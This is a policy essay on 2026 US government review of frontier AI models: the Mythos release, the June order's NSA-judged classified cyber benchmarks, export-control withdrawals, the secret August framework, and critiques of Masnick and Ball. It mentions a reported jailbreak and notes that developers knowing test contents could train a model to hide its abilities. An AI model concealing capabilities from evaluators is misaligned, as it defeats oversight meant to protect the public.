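Judging the plan and the order separately is fairer than Masnick's single verdict. He gives good reasons to dislike the order, but he calls the combined effect negative without weighing most of the plan. He might have reached the same verdict anyway, because the plan's recommendations are easy to ignore. Mowshowitz himself thought many of them were too weak to achieve their goals. He asked how the government would make sure it tested models before their release, and what it would do if it found something dangerous.

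## The return of government model review in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company kept it from the public. It gave about 50 organisations access so that they could repair their products before hackers had a similar model. Platformer reported that the White House objected on security grounds when Anthropic wanted to raise the number to 120. Officials had no specific authority to block a release. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* pointed out that Anthropic could in theory have ignored them, at the risk of worsening its already poor relations with the administration.

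### From the first reports to the June order

On 4 May, the New York Times reported that the administration was discussing a working group on AI oversight, and that one option was formal government review of new models. Some officials wanted the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence, to help run the review. Masnick responded in Techdirt the next day. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) described another proposal, which would have required the Pentagon to test models that federal, state and local governments use.

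On 5 May, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined OpenAI and Anthropic in letting the Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported.

Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, described the infighting that followed. The Commerce Department wanted to keep model testing at its own centre, but the intelligence agencies wanted the job too. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested a licensing system like the one for new medicines, which brought a public rebuke from the White House chief of staff. A draft order invited companies to submit their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but called off the ceremony, telling reporters he did not want to get in the way of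 America's lead over China.

He signed an order on 2 June after all. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, described the shelved draft as "nearly identical", though the 90 days had become 30. The testing scheme is in section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) and has four steps:

1. Officials write classified benchmarks for a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold.
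2. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model crosses the threshold and so counts as a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

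News reports usually describe the 30 days as ending with the public release. Under Trump's order, they end with the release to trusted partners, so the public could have to wait longer.

Trump also wrote that nothing in section 3 authorises a compulsory licence. Just Security, a law and policy site, argued that he could not lawfully have created one anyway without a statute, and the order invokes none. But this provision limits only what officials can do under section 3. Officials kept their other legal powers, and the Commerce Department used one ten days later.

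### The restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 June, the department used export-control law to make Anthropic withdraw two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the department apparently acted because Amazon had reported a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Officials had run no formal test and had no agreed threshold for what made a model too dangerous.

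An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog expressed doubt that the export rules covered this case. Officials could in principle have classified the models themselves as controlled goods, but the category for model weights would have come from a Biden rule that Trump's Commerce Department had rescinded in May 2025.

According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI was next, confirming on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of government-vetted users.

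### The August framework

The White House finished its testing framework in early August and briefed leading AI companies on the 4th. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. Besides the 30-day access, the framework was expected to cover confidentiality, intellectual property and protection against insiders who might leak a model.

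Open models are reportedly exempt (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). The exemption may be temporary. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, cites two people with knowledge of the meeting who said Trump's advisers had ruled out testing open-weight models only for now. In the same article, Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said that a company cannot refuse once the White House considers its model a security risk.

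The framework was still unpublished in October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project had sued for the records and reached an agreement with the administration in September. As of early November, the administration had declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

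| | Testing agreements, August 2024 | June 2026 order | August 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| In law | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| In practice | Voluntary | Officials restricted two companies' models by other means before the scheme was ready | Hard to refuse, according to critics |
| Who reviews | AI Safety Institute, within NIST | NSA director decides which models count | NSA has a key role; the rest is unpublished |
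| Public criteria | No fixed pass mark; the institute published some results | No, the benchmarks are classified | No |
| Models covered | Major new models from OpenAI and Anthropic | Models above a threshold for cyber abilities | Unpublished; open models reportedly exempt |
| After a bad result | The institute could suggest improvements but not block release | No power to block release | Unpublished |

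### A worse version of Biden's reviews?

In his May Techdirt article, Masnick argued that Trump's officials habitually tear things up, discover they needed them, and "rush to recreate them in a much sloppier, worse version". He thought they were now doing this with model testing. This time, he wrote, intelligence agencies might replace the standards experts and get some power to approve or reject models.

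The voluntary tests had survived the repeal of the Biden order, so "recreate" is not quite right. The export rules are a better example of the habit Masnick describes. He does not mention that officials had rescinded the rule that might have given them a firmer legal basis for restricting Anthropic's models.

He also overstated his evidence. He wrote that the administration was "planning to demand" a look at all new models, but the report he quoted described a discussion of several options. Under the order Trump signed, the government asks for access, and only to models with advanced cyber abilities. The NSA may want broader access. In late August, its deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

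Masnick was right about the move towards intelligence agencies. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) stressed that the NSA's director, rather than a civilian body such as NIST, makes the final decision on which models count. The White House also issued a directive that month to the Commerce Department's testing centre, and Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* treated the directive as a serious blow to the centre.

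One good reason to involve the NSA is that, as Kahn noted, the centre's experts do not necessarily have access to classified information or the security agencies' skill in advanced hacking. But the NSA also breaks into foreign computers, so, unlike a standards body, it has a motive to keep some software flaws secret. Masnick answers "everything" when he asks what could go wrong, but he does not make this argument.

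The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, described an alternative proposed by Dean Ball, who helped write Trump's AI Action Plan, and Kevin Frazier. A few weeks before releasing a model with significant new abilities, a company would share it with the Commerce Department's centre, which would warn the rest of the government about any threats. This would need no new law and would keep the testing with the experts Masnick trusts.

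Masnick's second article, published in Techdirt in late June, has stronger evidence. By then the government had taken two models off the market and limited the release of a third. The Biden order had given officials no power to do either. Masnick concluded that Trump had gone "way further" than Biden ever suggested. He treats the restrictions as one policy, although Anthropic was under a legal directive, OpenAI gave in to pressure, and neither case went through the testing scheme in the June order.

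He also cited reports that the administration was furious with Meta for refusing to let officials examine its models before release. This suggests that a company could still refuse, but not without consequences.

### Who gets the regulatory moat

Masnick's third article, published in Techdirt on 6 August, is his last known piece on the subject. He wrote that the process was "much more about which companies get to set up which regulatory moats" than about innovation or the public. He relied on a New York Times report about lobbying. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared that Anthropic and OpenAI would persuade the White House to impose tighter restrictions, which might leave those two companies permanently ahead. The executives worked together on a case for open-source models.

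The exemption for open models is a problem for this argument. If Anthropic and OpenAI had written the rules to protect themselves, they would have wanted the rules to cover their cheaper open competitors. Instead, a startup that releases its weights does not have to pass a review. This is close to what Masnick wanted when he defended open models about a week earlier, but he mentions the exemption only in a quotation from another outlet and does not consider how it affects his argument.

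The lobbying does support the weaker claim that large companies with access to the White House, including Nvidia and Meta, got a rule they liked. The exemption is also hard to justify on security grounds alone, since a capable open model could help hackers as much as a closed one. Officials may have had practical reasons, such as the difficulty of getting Chinese developers to volunteer, but without the text there is no way to tell how much the lobbying mattered.

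Masnick's objection to the secrecy is stronger. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview and that a coalition of left and right wanted the rules published. A new company with a closed model cannot know where the threshold is or what officials will ask for, while OpenAI and Anthropic can ask people they have already met. For now this affects few newcomers, because few have a model nearly as capable as Mythos. The choice of trusted partners could matter more, because a company on the list can use a powerful new model before its competitors do.

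Masnick guesses that the White House may be hiding the rules because they would reveal who wrote them. There is also a more ordinary reason to keep the test questions secret, since developers who know exactly what a test contains can train a model to do well on it or to hide what it can do. But that does not explain why the White House would hide the rules for choosing partners or protecting companies' data.

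### What the investors wanted

In the June article, Masnick also tried to explain why Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who had blamed Biden's AI policy for their move to Trump, were not protesting. "The real complaint was never about policy", he wrote in Techdirt. He thinks they wanted access to power, and he offers three pieces of evidence.

One is their July 2024 podcast, in which they complained that Biden would not meet them and that Gary Gensler, the financial regulator leading a campaign against cryptocurrency, had turned down at least half a dozen requests. They spoke warmly of a three-hour dinner with Trump and of their friendship with his family.

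But they said they had met Biden's chief of staff, his national security adviser and his commerce secretary, which is more access than most investors get. They also spent part of the podcast discussing AI policy itself. Their arguments about the Biden order were poor, but they may have sincerely believed them.

Masnick's second piece of evidence is an interview with Jason Calacanis, another technology investor. Asked why Silicon Valley was so upset with Biden, Calacanis answered, "Because Biden didn't return their calls." He said business people like a government they can deal with, even if they have to flatter the president and bring him gifts. Masnick treats this as a confession, but Calacanis was describing other people and said the belief was not his own. He also said access is valuable because "you can shape policy". If so, it is hard to separate wanting access from caring about policy.

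Masnick's last piece of evidence is that he could find "no public indication" that either man regretted his choice after the government restricted the models. This is his best evidence, because both had objected so loudly to a much milder policy. Still, they may have complained in private or been afraid to criticise a president who punishes companies.

The fight over the May order is evidence against the theory, at least as it applies to Trump's technology allies in general. Kahn reports that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI adviser until March, all lobbied Trump not to sign it. Sacks reportedly feared that voluntary tests would become a licensing system in practice and that a later president could make them compulsory. Andreessen and Horowitz had made much the same objection to Biden's policy, and Sacks made it to a president he supported.

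None of the three is Andreessen or Horowitz, and both Musk and Zuckerberg have AI companies to protect. They got their way by calling the president, which is the kind of influence Calacanis described. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who thought the draft was about as mild as a serious response could be, saw the episode as evidence that the White House had no reliable process for settling such disagreements. Masnick leaves the episode out of his June article, although it is evidence that these men cared about policy and that their access to the president let them influence it.

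404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* describes the outcome as self-inflicted. On that view, the investors did want faster AI development but misjudged Trump. This would also explain their silence, since people seldom publicize their large mistakes.

### Dean Ball and the security case

Ball criticises the policy as harshly as Masnick does. In *What Should Be Done*, published by the Foundation for American Innovation on 26 June 2026, he argued that the supposedly voluntary programme was really a compulsory licensing system. He added that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", including the administration. Masnick quotes these points with approval but disagrees with Ball about why officials changed course. Ball thinks they did so because the models had become so capable that old warnings about AI were coming true. Masnick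 calls this "the charitable read" and prefers the "simpler explanation" in the Calacanis interview.

The interview might explain why investors put up with Trump, but not why his officials began restricting models in 2026. If the officials had been acting for the investors, they should have left the models alone. The timing also supports Ball, because the administration had dismissed talk of AI safety for more than a year and changed its mind within weeks of the Mythos announcement. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) likewise concluded that AI had crossed a threshold no administration could ignore.

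Some of the best evidence for the danger appeared on Masnick's own site, Techdirt, which republished a ProPublica report describing a recording of a Microsoft meeting in mid-May. In April alone, Mythos had found 90 "critical" and 141 "important" bugs in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. Managers were rushing to fix them by 31 May, when they expected the rest of the world to have caught up. In late June, the intelligence agencies of the United States and four allies warned that the time for such repairs would run out within months.

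This is a strong argument for letting defenders use a powerful model before everyone else can, but a weaker one for the current framework. Anthropic had already given defenders a head start voluntarily, and 30 days is short for a SharePoint team that expected to be "busy for months". A review would be more useful with a less cautious developer, but such a developer might not volunteer.

Ball's explanation has limits too, because capability alone does not explain why officials treated Anthropic and OpenAI differently in May. Kahn reported that they were blocking wider access to Anthropic's Mythos but had not applied the same scrutiny to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which tests by OpenAI and a British government institute had found almost as capable. The administration was also in a legal fight with Anthropic over military use of its models, which gives some support to Masnick's suspicion that officials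 reward friends and punish enemies. By late June, however, officials were restricting OpenAI as well.

Trump also faced pressure from his own supporters. More than 60 of them, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, signed a letter in May urging him to test and approve powerful models before release. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, 79% of Republican voters favoured such tests.

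Masnick hardly responds to the security case. His May article does not mention Mythos. In June he remarks that the government shut down Anthropic's models "even as the NSA itself was finding them useful", but a model that helps the NSA find flaws could help a hostile government do the same. Masnick could have accepted Ball's explanation and still condemned the policy. Ball himself accepts that the danger is real but thinks the government's response is a mess.
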